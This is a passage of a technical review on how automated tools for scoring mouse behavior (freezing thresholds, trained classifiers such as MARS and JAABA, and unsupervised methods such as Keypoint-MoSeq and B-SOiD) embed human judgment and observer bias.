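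The same numerical setting may mean different things in different programs, because they calculate motion differently. *Systematic Review and Methodological Considerations for the Use of Single Prolonged Stress* (2021) recommends that studies report their working definition of freezing, regardless of whether people or software did the scoring.

### Calibrating software against a person

Most advice on choosing a threshold is to compare the software's output with what a person sees. When EthoVision measures freezing, it colors the changing pixels purple. Noldus' *EthoVision XT 18* manual advises users to start with the default threshold and adjust it so that "when the animal is completely still, those pixels are almost completely absent". The user has to decide when the animal is completely still, so that person's judgment affects how the software scores every later video.

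Amorim and colleagues automated this adjustment in a free program called Phobos. The user watches one two-minute video and presses a button whenever the animal starts or stops freezing. Phobos divides the video into six 20-second blocks and scores them with many combinations of motion threshold and minimum duration. The tests used 540 combinations, with thresholds from 100 to 6,000 pixels in steps of 100 and durations from zero to two seconds in steps of 0.25 seconds.

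The program keeps the ten combinations whose scores correlate best with the user's. For each one, it fits a straight line to its scores plotted against the user's, then keeps the five combinations with slopes closest to 1. From these it picks the one whose intercept is closest to zero. A line with a slope of 1 that passes through zero means that 10 seconds of freezing scored by hand is also 10 seconds by software. The slope and intercept steps guard against the kind of constant excess that Luyten and colleagues found, which correlation would miss.

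Six blocks are not much data for choosing among so many combinations, and Amorim and colleagues found that the choice of calibration video could matter a great deal. Phobos warns the user if the animal froze for less than 10% or more than 90% of the video, because one state is then too rare to compare with the other. It also checks how well the chosen settings fit, but in the tests this check had a specificity of about 62%, so it passed more than a third of the videos that led to poor scores on the rest of the set.

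Four people then scored four sets of videos by hand and also calibrated Phobos. On the clearest set, every correlation was above 0.93, whether between two people, two calibrations, or a person and a calibration. On the worst set, which had poor contrast and a diagonal camera angle, the software's scores did not correlate significantly with anyone's. Phobos saved the users most of the scoring, but when the video was good, scores from their different calibrations still varied about as much as their own hand scores.

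An earlier experiment shows how a program's settings can depend on one person's definition of a behavior. Patel, Gullotti and colleagues (2014), in *An open-source toolbox for automated phenotyping of mice in behavioral tasks*, measured how long mice spent interacting with objects. Their program draws a line forward from the mouse's nose and records an interaction when the line touches the object. To set the line's length, a user labels each frame of a video as "interacting" or "not interacting", and the program tries lengths from zero to six inches to find the one that best reproduces those labels. When three users labelled the same video, the program found a slightly different length for each.

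Two expert observers, User A and User B, scored 40 videos by hand. User A calibrated the program on three of the videos, chosen at random, and the program then scored all 40. Patel and colleagues compared the results using limits of agreement, which give the range expected to contain about 95% of the differences between two sets of scores. The limits were −8.62% and 14.6% between the program and User A, and −17% and 21.8% between User A and User B, a range about two-thirds wider.

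User A both calibrated the program and supplied the scores used to judge it, so its agreement with User A does not show that it is more reliable than a second expert. Suppose User A counts a mouse as interacting when it faces the object from up to two inches away, while User B requires it to come within one inch. Calibrating on User A's labels would set the threshold at about two inches, so the program and User A would agree with each other and disagree with User B. If User B had calibrated the program, the threshold would be shorter and User A would be the one who disagreed.

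Patel and colleagues explain the closer agreement in essentially this way. A more informative test would compare the program with User B, who did not help calibrate it. If the program differed from User B about as much as User A did, that would suggest the calibration had captured User A's personal definition as well as whatever the two experts shared.

A program that copies one person still has advantages. It has no observer drift, and User A's expectations about a particular mouse have little chance to affect that mouse's score, because the program never uses User A's judgments of the other 37 videos. As with tracking, this protection weakens if someone who knows the treatments corrects the output by hand. Patel and colleagues describe scrolling through the frames marked as interactions and removing false positives, which took less than a minute per video.

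BehaviorDEPOT's thresholds also come from human judgment, though its rule is easier to inspect. An expert marked freezing in three videos (27,000 frames in total), and Gabriel and colleagues looked for the measurements and thresholds that best matched those labels. On separate videos, the rule's precision was 0.86 and its recall 0.92 with a high-speed camera, and 0.98 and 0.88 with an ordinary webcam. The team labelled freezing in some videos from two other laboratories and adjusted the thresholds again for that footage.

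Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that human bias is "not completely absent" from a rule built on human definitions. But a reader can see that the limit is 0.59 cm per second and argue for a different one. That is harder with the commercial programs they criticize, whose algorithms are hidden. It is also hard with a classifier learned from labelled examples, which usually applies its own threshold to a score instead of a speed.

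### Zone borders and contact distances

Researchers make similar choices when they draw zones on the floor of an arena. Tests of anxiety measure how long a mouse spends in exposed areas, on the assumption that an anxious mouse avoids them. Patel and colleagues used a raised, ring-shaped track with two walled sections and two open ones. Their program records an entry into an open section only when more than 95% of the mouse's body, including its center, is inside. Gabriel and colleagues used a plus-shaped maze and counted an entry into an arm when the middle of the mouse's back crossed the border.

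If a mouse leans out until the middle of its back is over the border while keeping its hindquarters behind the wall, it has entered the open area under the second rule but not the first. If a drug makes mice lean out more often without making them leave the walled area, measured time in the open will increase only under the second rule. Brown's observers and tracking system differed in much the same way on when a mouse had crossed a line.

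The experimenter also chooses the size of each zone. Gabriel and colleagues used a square arena 50 cm on each side and defined its center as a 25 cm square, a quarter of the floor. Moving each side of the center square outward by 2.5 cm would raise its share to 36%. Noldus supplies a template for this test but tells users to adjust the center and border zones if necessary.

Gabriel and colleagues counted a mouse as exploring an object when its nose was within 2 cm of the object and its head was turned toward it, excluding time spent on top of the object. These rules leave little to interpret once the researcher has drawn the zone, but redrawing it after seeing where the treated mice spent their time can still change the result.

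### Adjusting the threshold after seeing the results

Suppose a researcher expects the treatment in the invented example to reduce freezing. With a threshold of 10, the software scores more freezing in the treated animal than in the control, so the researcher suspects a scoring error and rechecks the videos. The control animal seems only to be breathing during several seconds that the software counted as movement. The researcher raises the threshold to 18, and the software now counts those seconds as freezing. The treated animal's freezing score is now lower than the control's, as predicted.

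The correction may be right, but if the first result had matched the prediction, the researcher would have had little reason to look for errors. The researcher's expectation affected the outcome by determining when the checking started and stopped, even though the software applied the same rule to both animals. Hiding each animal's treatment during the video check would not help much if the researcher could see the group averages after every change of threshold.

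Trying several thresholds also makes a false positive more likely. If a treatment has no effect, a single test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of giving a significant result. With three thresholds, the chance that at least one does so can be as high as 15%. It is usually lower, because neighboring thresholds tend to give similar results, but also varying the minimum duration and the gap filling can raise it again.

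Fixing the threshold in advance prevents researchers from adjusting it to fit the results they expect. In *Dopamine D1-like receptors modulate synchronized oscillations in the hippocampal–prefrontal–amygdala circuit* (2023), the researchers set it at 100 pixels per frame by comparing automatic and manual scores from data they had already published, so the new results could not influence it. In *Neonatal AAV gene therapy rescues hearing in a mouse model* (2020), the researchers chose a threshold by inspecting videos of freezing mice, then used it for every experiment. Using one threshold applies the same rule to every animal, but it protects against the researchers' expectations only if they choose it before comparing the groups.

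A fixed threshold can also be wrong. Luyten and colleagues chose theirs in advance from published work and used it throughout, but it still overestimated freezing in one chamber. Researchers who discover such an error need a way to correct it, and the safest time is before they learn which animals are in which group.

Deriving the threshold from the data reduces personal judgment but does not eliminate it. To score freezing, Patel and colleagues filmed an empty chamber for one minute and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the motion their software measured there. This adapts the threshold to each camera's noise without anyone watching a mouse. But they chose the 95th percentile because it best matched human observers' scores. An empty chamber also contains no breathing, so its noise can't be used to determine how much movement to allow in a living animal.

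Phobos and BehaviorDEPOT account for breathing because they fit their thresholds to videos of real animals that a person has scored. The software searches for a threshold without regard to the hypothesis, but the person still chooses which videos to score and which movements break a freeze. If that person knows which animals received the treatment and scores them more leniently, the software will fit its threshold to the biased scores. Applying the same threshold to both groups removes some of the favoritism but can still shift the difference between them, as the invented example shows.

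## Classifiers trained on human labels

A threshold works for freezing because freezing is little more than a lack of movement, but no single measurement distinguishes a mouse that is sniffing another mouse from one that is about to bite it. For behaviors like these, researchers usually label examples by hand and use them to train a classifier, a program that learns a rule from the examples and uses it to assign a behavior label to each frame.

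JAABA, which Kabra and colleagues released in 2013, lets users train a classifier interactively. SimBA, which Nilsson and colleagues released in 2020, works in many kinds of arena, but users have to train its classifiers themselves. MARS comes with trained classifiers for attack, mounting and close investigation (sniffing at close range). In all three programs, people supply the labels, and the software does the measuring and fitting.

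### How a classifier turns coordinates into behavior

The first step is to calculate features, which are measurements such as speed, distance and angle. MARS calculates 270 of them, mostly from the seven keypoints on each mouse. They include the distance between the two heads and the angle a mouse would have to turn to face the other.

One frame is rarely enough to identify a behavior, so the programs also summarize each feature over short stretches of time around the frame, a method that JAABA introduced. MARS takes the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum over windows of about 0.1, 0.37 and 0.7 seconds. Suppose two mice have their noses 1 cm apart. If the distance stays near 1 cm for the whole 0.7 seconds, its standard deviation is close to zero, which fits sniffing, but if it jumps between 1 and 6 cm, the standard deviation is large, which fits a fight. With these summaries, MARS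 has 3,144 numbers for every frame.

Next, a person watches the videos and labels the frames. MARS's written definition of attack includes biting, tussling, and the moments in between when the resident closely chases the fleeing intruder. It excludes pauses in which the mice face each other without interacting. Only short chases between attacks count as attack, but the definition gives no cutoff in seconds.

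Segalin and colleagues also had to decide how to handle labels that did not fit the three categories. In a few videos, someone had marked "attempted attack", in which the intruder stands on its hind legs to defend itself while the resident circles or rears up at it. After looking at these bouts, they grouped them with close investigation, which they thought the behavior resembled more closely. This choice is defensible, but it means that a laboratory measuring aggression with MARS is using a classifier trained to count some threats as close investigation.

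The program then searches for a rule that reproduces the labels. SimBA and MARS both build this rule from many decision trees. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the mice are less than 2 cm apart and, if so, whether the resident is moving faster than 10 cm per second. The program sets the questions and cut-offs automatically. SimBA uses a random forest, which trains each tree separately on a random sample of the labelled frames and then combines the trees' votes. MARS uses gradient boosting, which trains each new tree to correct the errors left by the earlier ones.

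In gradient boosting, each tree adds a number to a running total z, and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the total into a probability. If three trees in the attack classifier contribute 0.9, 0.4 and −0.5 for a video frame, the total is 0.8 and the probability of attack is about 0.69. MARS runs a separate classifier for each behavior and labels the frame with the most probable one, or with "other" if no probability exceeds 0.5. If the classifier for close investigation returned 0.75 for the same frame, MARS would label it close investigation.

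Finally, MARS smooths the labels. Segalin and colleagues noticed that their classifiers often made errors lasting one to three frames, shorter than a typical bout. To correct them, MARS applies a hidden Markov model, which accounts for how likely a behavior is to continue from one frame to the next, and then averages over three frames.

Adjusting the 0.5 cut-off or the smoothing after seeing the results risks bias, just as it does with the settings used for freezing. A higher cut-off usually makes a classifier's detections more precise but causes it to miss more of the behavior.

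### JAABA's loop of labelling and correction

JAABA's users label only a few clear examples before training a classifier and having it score the rest of the footage. They then look for mistakes, label those frames correctly and train the classifier again, repeating until the results look right.

Correcting a classifier's errors saves a great deal of work when a behavior is rare, because it directs the user's effort to the frames the classifier gets wrong. In the videos used to train MARS, attack took up only 2.76% of frames, so a person who labelled 1,000 frames at random would find about 28 that showed attack and spend most of the time on frames that are easy to classify.

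It also lets the user's expectations influence the training examples, because the user decides where to look for errors. Someone who expects a drug to make mice aggressive might search the treated animals' videos for attacks the classifier missed, and the controls' videos for false alarms. Even if every correction were right, the new training examples would be lopsided.

The retrained classifier applies one rule to both groups, so the lopsided examples matter mainly if the groups move differently. They often do, since treatments are usually meant to change behavior. If the drug also slows the mice down, and the user labels several slow, ambiguous lunges by treated mice as attacks, the classifier may learn that slow lunges are attacks. It will then count them in both groups but find more of them in the treated mice.

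The user also sees the program's answer before giving their own, which could sway their decision on a doubtful frame. And because the user decides when to stop, they may stop once the group totals match the hypothesis. Hiding the treatments and totals from the labeller would prevent most of these biases. Labelling every frame of a fixed set of videos, as the MARS team did, also prevents the labeller from choosing which frames to label, though someone still has to choose the videos.

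### Eight trained people with the same definitions

Two people can label the same behavior differently, and so train different classifiers, even when neither expects a particular result. To measure how much labels differ, Segalin and colleagues had eight people from one laboratory at the California Institute of Technology score the same ten videos, each ten minutes long, for attack, mounting and close investigation. Seven had experience with mouse behavior, and the eighth had scored similar social behaviors in flies. All eight received the same written definitions.

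Two of the eight annotators had a markedly different style, marking far longer bouts of some behaviors, and the researchers left them out of most of the analysis. The other six still disagreed about when a behavior began, when investigation turned into attack, and whether several bouts in quick succession were really one. They differed more in the number of bouts they recorded than in the total time those bouts covered.

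The researchers measured agreement with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number: F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A program with 75% precision and 90% recall has an F1 of 0.82. F1 is useful for rare behaviors because it ignores the frames that both scorers leave unmarked. A program that never detected attack would be right on more than 97% of the frames in MARS's training videos, but its recall would be zero.

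F1 depends heavily on bout length. Suppose two people agree that an attack happened, but one marks its start and end five frames later than the other. If each marks 20 frames, they share 15 and their F1 is 0.75. If each marks 200 frames, they share 195 and their F1 is 0.975, although their disagreement about timing is the same. Segalin and colleagues found that annotators' F1 was lower in videos with shorter average bouts. A difference in F1 between studies may therefore reflect the length of the mice's bouts more than the consistency of the scorers.

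At least ten months later, all eight people scored two of the videos again. For attack and close investigation, they agreed with their own earlier scores more than they agreed with one another, which suggests that their disagreements were not just random slips. Among the six retained annotators, a randomly chosen comparison of a person with their earlier self had a higher F1 than a randomly chosen comparison of two different people 88% of the time for attack and 81% for close investigation. With all eight included, the figures were 91% and 86%, so leaving out the two unusual scorers did not create the effect. The researchers found no such difference for mounting.

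Two videos are a small sample, and the comparisons are not independent because they all involve the same few annotators. But the result supports Segalin and colleagues' conclusion that the annotators had different styles. Each person seems to have a stable idea of what an attack is, which the written definition doesn't fully control. Within one study, a personal style applied equally to every animal may do little harm. It becomes a problem when two laboratories compare results, or when other laboratories adopt a classifier that has learned the style.

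### Learning from one person

For keypoints, the MARS team used the median of five people's clicks. For behavior, they found that classifiers trained on several people's labels of the same actions were less accurate than those trained on a smaller set of labels from one person. They therefore trained the released classifiers on about seven hours of video labelled by one member of the laboratory, called "human 1" in the paper.

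When several people label the training data, contradictory labels are likely to reduce a classifier's accuracy. If one person marks the start of an attack at the first lunge and another at the first bite, the frames in between are labelled attack in one set and investigation in the other, even though their measurements are identical. No rule based on those measurements can match both sets of labels. Accuracy also depends on who labelled the test data. A classifier trained on six people's labels would do worse on a test labelled by only one of them.

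Human 1 had also performed the experiments in the videos. A scorer who ran the experiments may recognize the animals and remember what was done to them, which makes blind scoring difficult. But any expectations about those mice matter less when researchers use the classifier on other experiments.

The choice of training videos also involved judgment. Sun, Wild and colleagues (2021), who reused these videos in *The Multi-Agent Behavior Dataset*, report that they were chosen from a larger collection. Each video had to have labels that the person who made them judged to be of good quality, and the selection favored videos with a variety of social behavior. Sun and colleagues warn that their dataset may not fully represent the resident-intruder test because it leaves out videos in which the resident mostly ignored the intruder.

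A classifier can look more precise than it will be in ordinary use if the behavior it detects is more common in the training videos. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of attack frames and wrongly marks 1% of all other frames. If attack took up about 2.8% of frames, as in the training videos, then in 10,000 frames it would mark about 248 correctly and 97 wrongly, for a precision of 72%. If the mice were less aggressive and attack took up only 0.5% of frames, the same classifier would mark 45 correctly and about 100 wrongly, and its precision would fall to 31%.

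### What "human-level performance" means

Segalin and colleagues report that MARS classifies behavior at a human level. They tested it on the ten videos that the group had scored, first using human 1's labels as ground truth. They calculated MARS's precision and recall against those labels, then did the same for each of the other five people. MARS did about as well as the people on attack and close investigation, and slightly worse on mounting.

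In this test, "human-level" means that MARS matched human 1 about as well as a colleague did, not that it recognized attacks as well as a person by some independent standard. MARS also had the advantage of having learned from hours of human 1's labels, while the colleagues had only the written definitions and their own training. Patel and colleagues' comparison of their program with User A had the same problem. A more demanding standard would be whether MARS matches human 1's labels as closely as human 1 does when scoring the same video again.

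The researchers also assigned all the videos of a given resident mouse to either training or testing, so no resident in the test videos had appeared in MARS's training data. If they had instead divided the frames at random into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four, 96% of test frames would have been adjacent to a training frame. Adjacent frames are nearly identical, so a classifier could have scored well by matching test frames to near-copies in its training data.

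The researchers then replaced human 1's labels with the median of all six annotators, counting a frame as attack if at least three of them had marked it. MARS's precision and recall improved, particularly for attack, probably because human 1's labels contain occasional slips that no program could predict, and the median removes many of them. If MARS had mostly copied human 1's quirks, it should have done worse, because a frame that only human 1 called an attack no longer counted as one. The result suggests that MARS learned much of what the six annotators had in common.

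The median is a better test, but it still favors MARS slightly. Human 1 is one of the six annotators, and that person's label determines the median on every frame where exactly two of the other five marked the behavior. But when the researchers tested each person, they used the median of the other five, so no one's own labels counted toward the answer. The median also excludes the two people with the most unusual styles. The remaining six all worked in the same laboratory from definitions it had agreed on, so comparison with their median can't reveal a habit that most of them share.

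Segalin and colleagues also varied the strictness of MARS's cut-off, which traces a curve of precision against recall. The other annotators' scores against human 1 often fell close to that curve. This may mean that people differ largely in how readily they apply the label "attack", but the curve alone can't confirm it, because two scorers can have the same precision and recall while disagreeing with human 1 on different frames.

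### Finding out how annotators differ

A trained classifier contains a person's criterion, but that criterion is hard to read from thousands of measurements and a large set of decision trees. In *Interpreting Expert Annotation Differences in Animal Behavior*, Tjandrasuwita, Sun and colleagues (2021) tried to express each person's criterion as a short program. They fitted a separate program to each of nine experts' labels on ten of the MARS videos. Their method, program synthesis, searches many possible programs for one that is simple and makes few errors, scoring each by its error rate plus a penalty for complexity.

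Each program looks at five seconds of movement on either side of a frame. It picks one feature, such as speed, and gives a weight to the value at each moment. The weights follow a curve called a Morlet wavelet:

ψ(x) = e^(−½(xw/s)²) × cos(wx)

Here x is the position in the window, from −π at the start to π at the end, and the program learns s and w from the labels. The exponential makes the weights shrink with distance from the frame being scored, while the cosine lets them switch between positive and negative. The program learns one curve for before the frame and another for after. If the weights for speed are positive before the frame and mostly negative after it, the score is high when a mouse is slowing down. Two experts who label the same behavior might rely on different features or give weight to different moments.

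Programs that combined two of these filters were the most accurate at separating interaction from everything else. For aggression, a single yes-or-no question about one feature did about as well. Such a question is close to an ordinary threshold, so it may be possible to state some experts' criteria for aggression in a form that others could read and dispute.

Neuroscientists found the programs easy to interpret, but Tjandrasuwita and colleagues tested this only qualitatively. A program can reproduce someone's labels without using the same criteria. If mice that speed up also tend to get closer to each other, a program could use speed to reproduce labels that an expert based on distance.

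Sun and colleagues asked whether a classifier could learn a new person's labeling style from a few examples. Their dataset, CalMS21, includes a large set of labels from one annotator and smaller sets from five more people in the same laboratory, with six training videos for each of the five. Entrants in a public competition could first train a model on the original annotator's labels, and then had to adapt it to each of the other five people.

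The winning model assigned each annotator a code, a short list of numbers adjusted during training. Annotators who labeled behavior similarly ended up with similar codes. The codes for annotators 3 and 4 were similar to each other and different from the other three. Grouping annotators this way could help a laboratory identify which scorers need to discuss how they label behavior, but it does not show what they disagree about.

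The model reproduced some annotators' styles much better than others. Its F1 for close investigation was 0.904 for annotator 2 and 0.635 for annotator 3. The lower score could reflect the videos annotator 3 scored rather than careless labeling. The annotators had scored different sets of videos, with test sets ranging from about 76,000 to 364,000 frames, and some sets may have contained more short bouts or more ambiguous contact. The similarity between annotators 3 and 4 could also come partly from their videos.

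Sun and colleagues write that automated classification can be more objective than manual scoring. In the documentation for the same dataset, they describe manual labels as "inherently subjective" and warn that people in one laboratory can disagree about what counts as an attack even when they follow the same written definitions. Both statements can be true if "objective" means only that the program consistently applies the rule it learned from those labels.

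### Labels that leave less to interpret

Asking people simpler questions is another way to reduce disagreement. For *Mouse Lockbox Dataset*, Reiske, Boon and colleagues (2025) filmed mice opening small mechanical puzzles to reach an oat flake. They avoided labels such as "exploring" or "deliberately manipulating" because these depend on how the observer interprets the animal's intentions, and they worried that a program could learn that interpretation and carry it into later analyses. In their ethogram, a mouse is near a mechanism when its snout is within 1 cm of it, and touches the mechanism when at least one front paw does.

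Nine trained people labelled all the videos of two mice, with a randomly chosen pair scoring each video. Random pairing keeps one person's scoring style from being concentrated on a particular mouse or puzzle, though it does not make the scorers more accurate. The second set of labels gives a measure of disagreement. Labelling took between 6.2 and 11.5 times as long as the videos.

Reiske and colleagues also compared the people with a program not trained on the behavior labels. It tracks keypoints in three dimensions and applies a fixed rule, such as checking whether the snout is inside a box drawn around the mechanism. The table gives the range of F1 scores across the four mechanisms (a lever, a stick, a ball and a sliding door), allowing for timing differences of up to three frames.

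| Behavior | First and second person | First person and program |
|---|---|---|
| Snout near mechanism | 0.70 to 0.88 | 0.69 to 0.77 |
| Touching | 0.63 to 0.88 | 0.25 to 0.60 |
| Biting | 0.17 to 0.62 | 0.09 to 0.23 |

Scorers sometimes disagreed even when the definitions were literal. "The mouse bites the mechanism" requires no more insight into the animal's intentions than "the mouse touches it", but people agreed much less about biting. Reiske and colleagues attribute this to the bite itself rarely being visible on camera. Biting was also rarer than touching, which can lower F1. Scorers who can't see a behavior have to guess, and their expectations can influence the guess even when the definition is plain.

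Literal labels also postpone some of the interpretation. A researcher who wants to know whether a mouse was trying to open the door or just leaning on it still has to decide which combination of touches and bites counts as trying. But that decision becomes a rule in the analysis, which other researchers can read and change without relabelling the videos.

### Labels from fifteen laboratories

All the MARS and CalMS21 annotators belonged to one laboratory. Differences between laboratories are a larger obstacle. Ann Kennedy, one of MARS's developers, says that a classifier trained on one laboratory's data typically does not work for others. In September 2025, Kennedy and her colleagues launched the third Multi-Agent Behavior Challenge (MABe) to address this problem (Askham 2025, *Competition seeks new algorithms to classify social behavior in animals*). The series began with the CalMS21 competition.

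The organizers planned to give competitors pose data and hand-made labels from 15 laboratories, covering 36 behaviors, including sniffing, chasing and freezing. Competitors would train a model on these data and predict the labels for a new set of poses. All the videos showed interacting mice from above, but they differed in frame rate, mouse strain and the body parts tracked. In their *Call for datasets*, the organizers say they want classifiers that can detect a behavior across different experimental settings, and they promise to release the combined data after the contest.

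Kennedy told Askham that she wanted a representation of behavior unaffected by "lab-specific sources of noise". A different frame rate fits that description, but a different definition of attack is a consistent choice, not a random error. If one laboratory labels a short chase after a fight as attack and another labels the same movements as chasing, a model given only the movements has to get one of the labels wrong. If the model is also given the laboratory's name, it can learn a separate rule or cut-off for each laboratory and predict both sets of labels correctly.

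That model could score very well without finding a common definition, and it would have no basis for choosing between the two rules if a sixteenth laboratory wanted to use it. Shreya Saxena, a biomedical engineer at Yale University who was not involved in the contest, makes the broader point that a winning model does not necessarily advance the field.

### The case for a shared classifier

Segalin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no agreed definition of attack, mounting or investigation, and that MARS reflects one person's careful labels. They released it anyway because they think a shared standard is better than a separate one for each laboratory. If two laboratories use MARS in the same setup and find different amounts of attack, the difference can't come from one scorer being stricter than the other.

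A human scorer who leaves a laboratory takes their judgment with them, but a classifier keeps one person's criterion fixed for other laboratories to reuse. Those laboratories can inspect what the classifier does, though not easily how it does it. The MARS team published the training labels, so a critic can look up how human 1 scored a doubtful case. A laboratory that disagrees can train a second version on its own labels and run both on the same videos. If one version finds 40 seconds of attack and the other finds 55, the 15-second difference measures how much the choice of labels affects the result.

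A shared classifier also makes it practical to use old data to answer new questions. Segalin and colleagues used MARS to score 45 hours of video of mice from several lines, including BTBR, an inbred strain used as a model of autism. They confirmed an earlier finding that BTBR mice investigate other mice in shorter bouts. They then used the intruder's keypoints to divide investigation into sniffing of the face, body and genitals, and found that only the bouts directed at the face and genitals were significantly shorter. Scoring social behavior by hand usually takes three to four times the length of the video, so rescoring 45 hours would take 135 to 180 hours.

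MARS had been trained on labels from other experiments, so nobody could have adjusted them to make BTBR mice look less sociable. This protects against expectation bias better than training a classifier on the experiment a laboratory is about to analyze.

However, any mistake in the shared criterion spreads to everyone who uses it. If human 1 tended to label rough sniffing as attack, every laboratory that adopts MARS may overcount attacks in the same way, and their results will agree. Balph and Balph's warning about observers who share a hypothesis also applies here, because repeated tests with the same classifier are not independent. Laboratories can check for a shared error only if some of them continue to label videos themselves.

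A shared classifier can also recognize only the behaviors that its labellers chose to name. In the videos used to train MARS, 62.7% of frames are labelled "other", which covers everything except attack, mounting and close investigation, including grooming and walking around the cage.

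## Methods that find behavioral units without human labels

Unsupervised segmentation uses an algorithm to divide an animal's movement into recurring units, without human labels. Because it isn't limited to predefined behaviors, it can find patterns in the frames that MARS would label "other". It also seems a stronger remedy for observer bias than a trained classifier, which learns its labeler's criteria for behaviors such as attack.

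Hsu and Yttri (2021), in *B-SOiD, an open-source unsupervised algorithm for identification and fast prediction of behaviors*, write that their program identifies behavior "without user bias". In *Long-Term Deep Phenotyping of Behavioral Traits of Mental Disorders in Mice*, a preprint describing a workflow for filming mice in their home cages, Jurek, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) claim that "unsupervised pipelines remove bias from the interpretation of behaviors". Whether these claims hold depends on how the programs find behavioral units and what people still have to decide.

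### How MoSeq divides movement into syllables

MoSeq, short for Motion Sequencing, models behavior as a series of short, recurring patterns of movement called syllables, such as a turn, a pause or a rear (standing up on the hind legs). The original version needed a depth camera, which records the distance to each point in the image. *Keypoint-MoSeq* (Weinreb, Pearl and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to the keypoints that programs such as DeepLabCut and SLEAP produce.

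Keypoint-MoSeq first moves and rotates the keypoints in each frame so that the mouse is always in the same place and facing the same way. It then compresses their coordinates. Eight keypoints filmed from above have 16 coordinates, but body parts tend to move together, so four numbers were enough to capture 90% of the variation in posture.

Each syllable has its own rule for predicting the next posture from the previous three:

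xₜ = A(xₜ₋₃, xₜ₋₂, xₜ₋₁) + b + noise

Here xₜ is the posture in frame t, and A and b are numbers that differ from one syllable to the next. As a simplified example, posture could be just the height of the nose. The rule for a pause might predict no change between frames, while the rule for a rear predicts a rise of 5 mm. If the nose stays at 20 mm for several frames and then moves to 25, 30 and 35 mm, the pause rule stops fitting at the first rise, so the program is likely to put a boundary there. The program finds these rules itself by alternating between assigning frames to syllables and adjusting each syllable's rule to fit its frames. It repeats these two steps hundreds of times.

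When Weinreb and colleagues applied the original MoSeq to keypoints, it registered tracking jitter as changes in behavior and produced implausibly short syllables. Smoothing the coordinates removed the jitter but also blurred real transitions. Their new version estimates how noisy each keypoint is in each frame, so if the tail base jumps across the image while the rest of the body stays put, the model can treat the jump as a tracking error.

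The model also needs an assumption about how long syllables last, or it might switch rules too often. A parameter called stickiness, or κ (kappa), adjusts this assumption by raising the probability that a syllable continues into the next frame. If that probability is 0.9, syllables last 10 frames on average, or a third of a second at 30 frames per second. At 0.95, the average is 20 frames, or two-thirds of a second. These averages are only starting assumptions, and the movement in the video can make any particular syllable shorter or longer.

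Weinreb and colleagues set κ by hand for each dataset, adjusting it until the median syllable lasted 400 milliseconds, because earlier work with depth cameras had found frequent abrupt changes in mouse movement on roughly that timescale. They later report that syllables in two public datasets also lasted about 400 milliseconds. This shows that the adjustment worked, but it is not independent evidence that mouse behavior comes in units of that length.

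Two tests suggest that keypoint-MoSeq finds real boundaries between units of behavior, called syllables. Sensors on the heads of mice recorded sudden changes in acceleration and direction when the program switched syllables. The program also did not find distinct syllables in artificial coordinates that contained no separate units, which suggests that it does not simply divide any movement into pieces of the requested length.

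### How B-SOiD groups similar moments

B-SOiD sorts moments of movement by how similar they are. In their main tests, Hsu and Yttri filmed mice from below and tracked six keypoints on the body, which were the snout, the four paws and the tail base. The program averages or sums the movement over windows of 100 milliseconds and calculates 36 features for each window. These are the 15 distances between pairs of keypoints, the 15 changes in the angle of the line joining each pair, and the distance each of the six keypoints moved.

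The UMAP method then compresses the features into fewer dimensions while keeping similar moments close together. For a set of six mice, it reduced 36 features to 11 dimensions. The clustering method HDBSCAN finds crowded regions separated by sparse ones, and each crowded region becomes a behavioral unit. B-SOiD then trains a random forest, the kind of classifier that SimBA uses, to predict the cluster from the original features. The trained classifier can label new videos without repeating the clustering.

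The classifier matched the clusters more than 90% of the time on held-out data. Because the clusters served as ground truth, this shows that they are consistent enough for a classifier to learn, but not that each one corresponds to a real behavior.

The user sets the size of the smallest cluster. An hour of video contains 36,000 windows of 100 milliseconds. If the smallest cluster is 1% of them, a behavior needs at least 36 seconds in total to form its own cluster. If a mouse scratches for only 20 seconds, the method will merge the scratching with another behavior or treat it as noise. If the user lowers the minimum to 0.5%, or 18 seconds, scratching can become a separate unit.

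B-SOiD can make distinctions that a human scorer might not have thought to make. Without instruction, it separated face grooming, head grooming and body licking, which researchers had described decades earlier. Hsu and Yttri then compared four normal mice with four in which they had destroyed certain cells in the striatum, a brain region involved in selecting actions. The lesioned mice made faster and longer strokes when grooming their faces, but not when grooming their heads. The sample was small, but a scorer using a single "grooming" label could not have noticed this difference.

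### How the minimum duration changes the count

A hypothetical two-second example shows why the expected duration matters. A mouse walks for 0.6 seconds, pauses for 0.2, walks for 0.3, turns for 0.2 and rears for 0.7. Suppose a program merges any unit shorter than a set minimum duration into the unit before it.

| Minimum duration | Units recorded | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | Walk, pause, walk, turn, rear | 5 |
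| 0.3 seconds | Walk (1.3 seconds), rear (0.7 seconds) | 2 |

If a drug makes mice take brief pauses more often, the shorter minimum duration will reveal the extra pauses, while the longer one will count them as part of walking. Either setting can be appropriate, since a researcher studying hesitation would want the pauses and one studying how far mice travel might not.

Keypoint-MoSeq has no strict minimum duration for a unit, but changing κ has a similar effect. When Weinreb and colleagues applied it to fruit flies with a short target duration, it divided fast walking into six units, each covering part of the stride. As they lengthened the target, the six units became two, then one that covered the whole stride. They suggest choosing the target based on whether the researcher wants to study parts of a stride or walking as a whole.

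### The other choices people make

Duration is one of several settings that affect which units a program finds. The table compares the settings used in the two papers' main mouse experiments.

| Choice | Keypoint-MoSeq | B-SOiD |
|---|---|---|
| Keypoints | Two ears and six points along the head and back | Snout, four paws and tail base |
| Compression | Enough dimensions to capture 90% of the variation | Enough dimensions to capture at least 70% |
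| Time window | Previous three frames | 100 milliseconds |
| Length or size of units | Median of 400 milliseconds | Smallest cluster set by the user |
| What to discard | Syllables with a frequency below 0.5% | Bouts shorter than 50 milliseconds in several analyses |
| Names | People name the syllables | People name the clusters |

Researchers also have to decide how to scale the features. If a program measures distance in millimeters and angle in degrees and treats one unit of each as equal, a 30-degree turn of the head counts ten times as much as a 3 mm step. Measuring the distance in micrometers instead would make the step count more than the turn, and the clusters could change even though the mouse's movements had not. Keypoint-MoSeq avoids this problem by giving each of its compressed dimensions the same variance, but this choice makes a minor variation in posture count as much as a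 major one.

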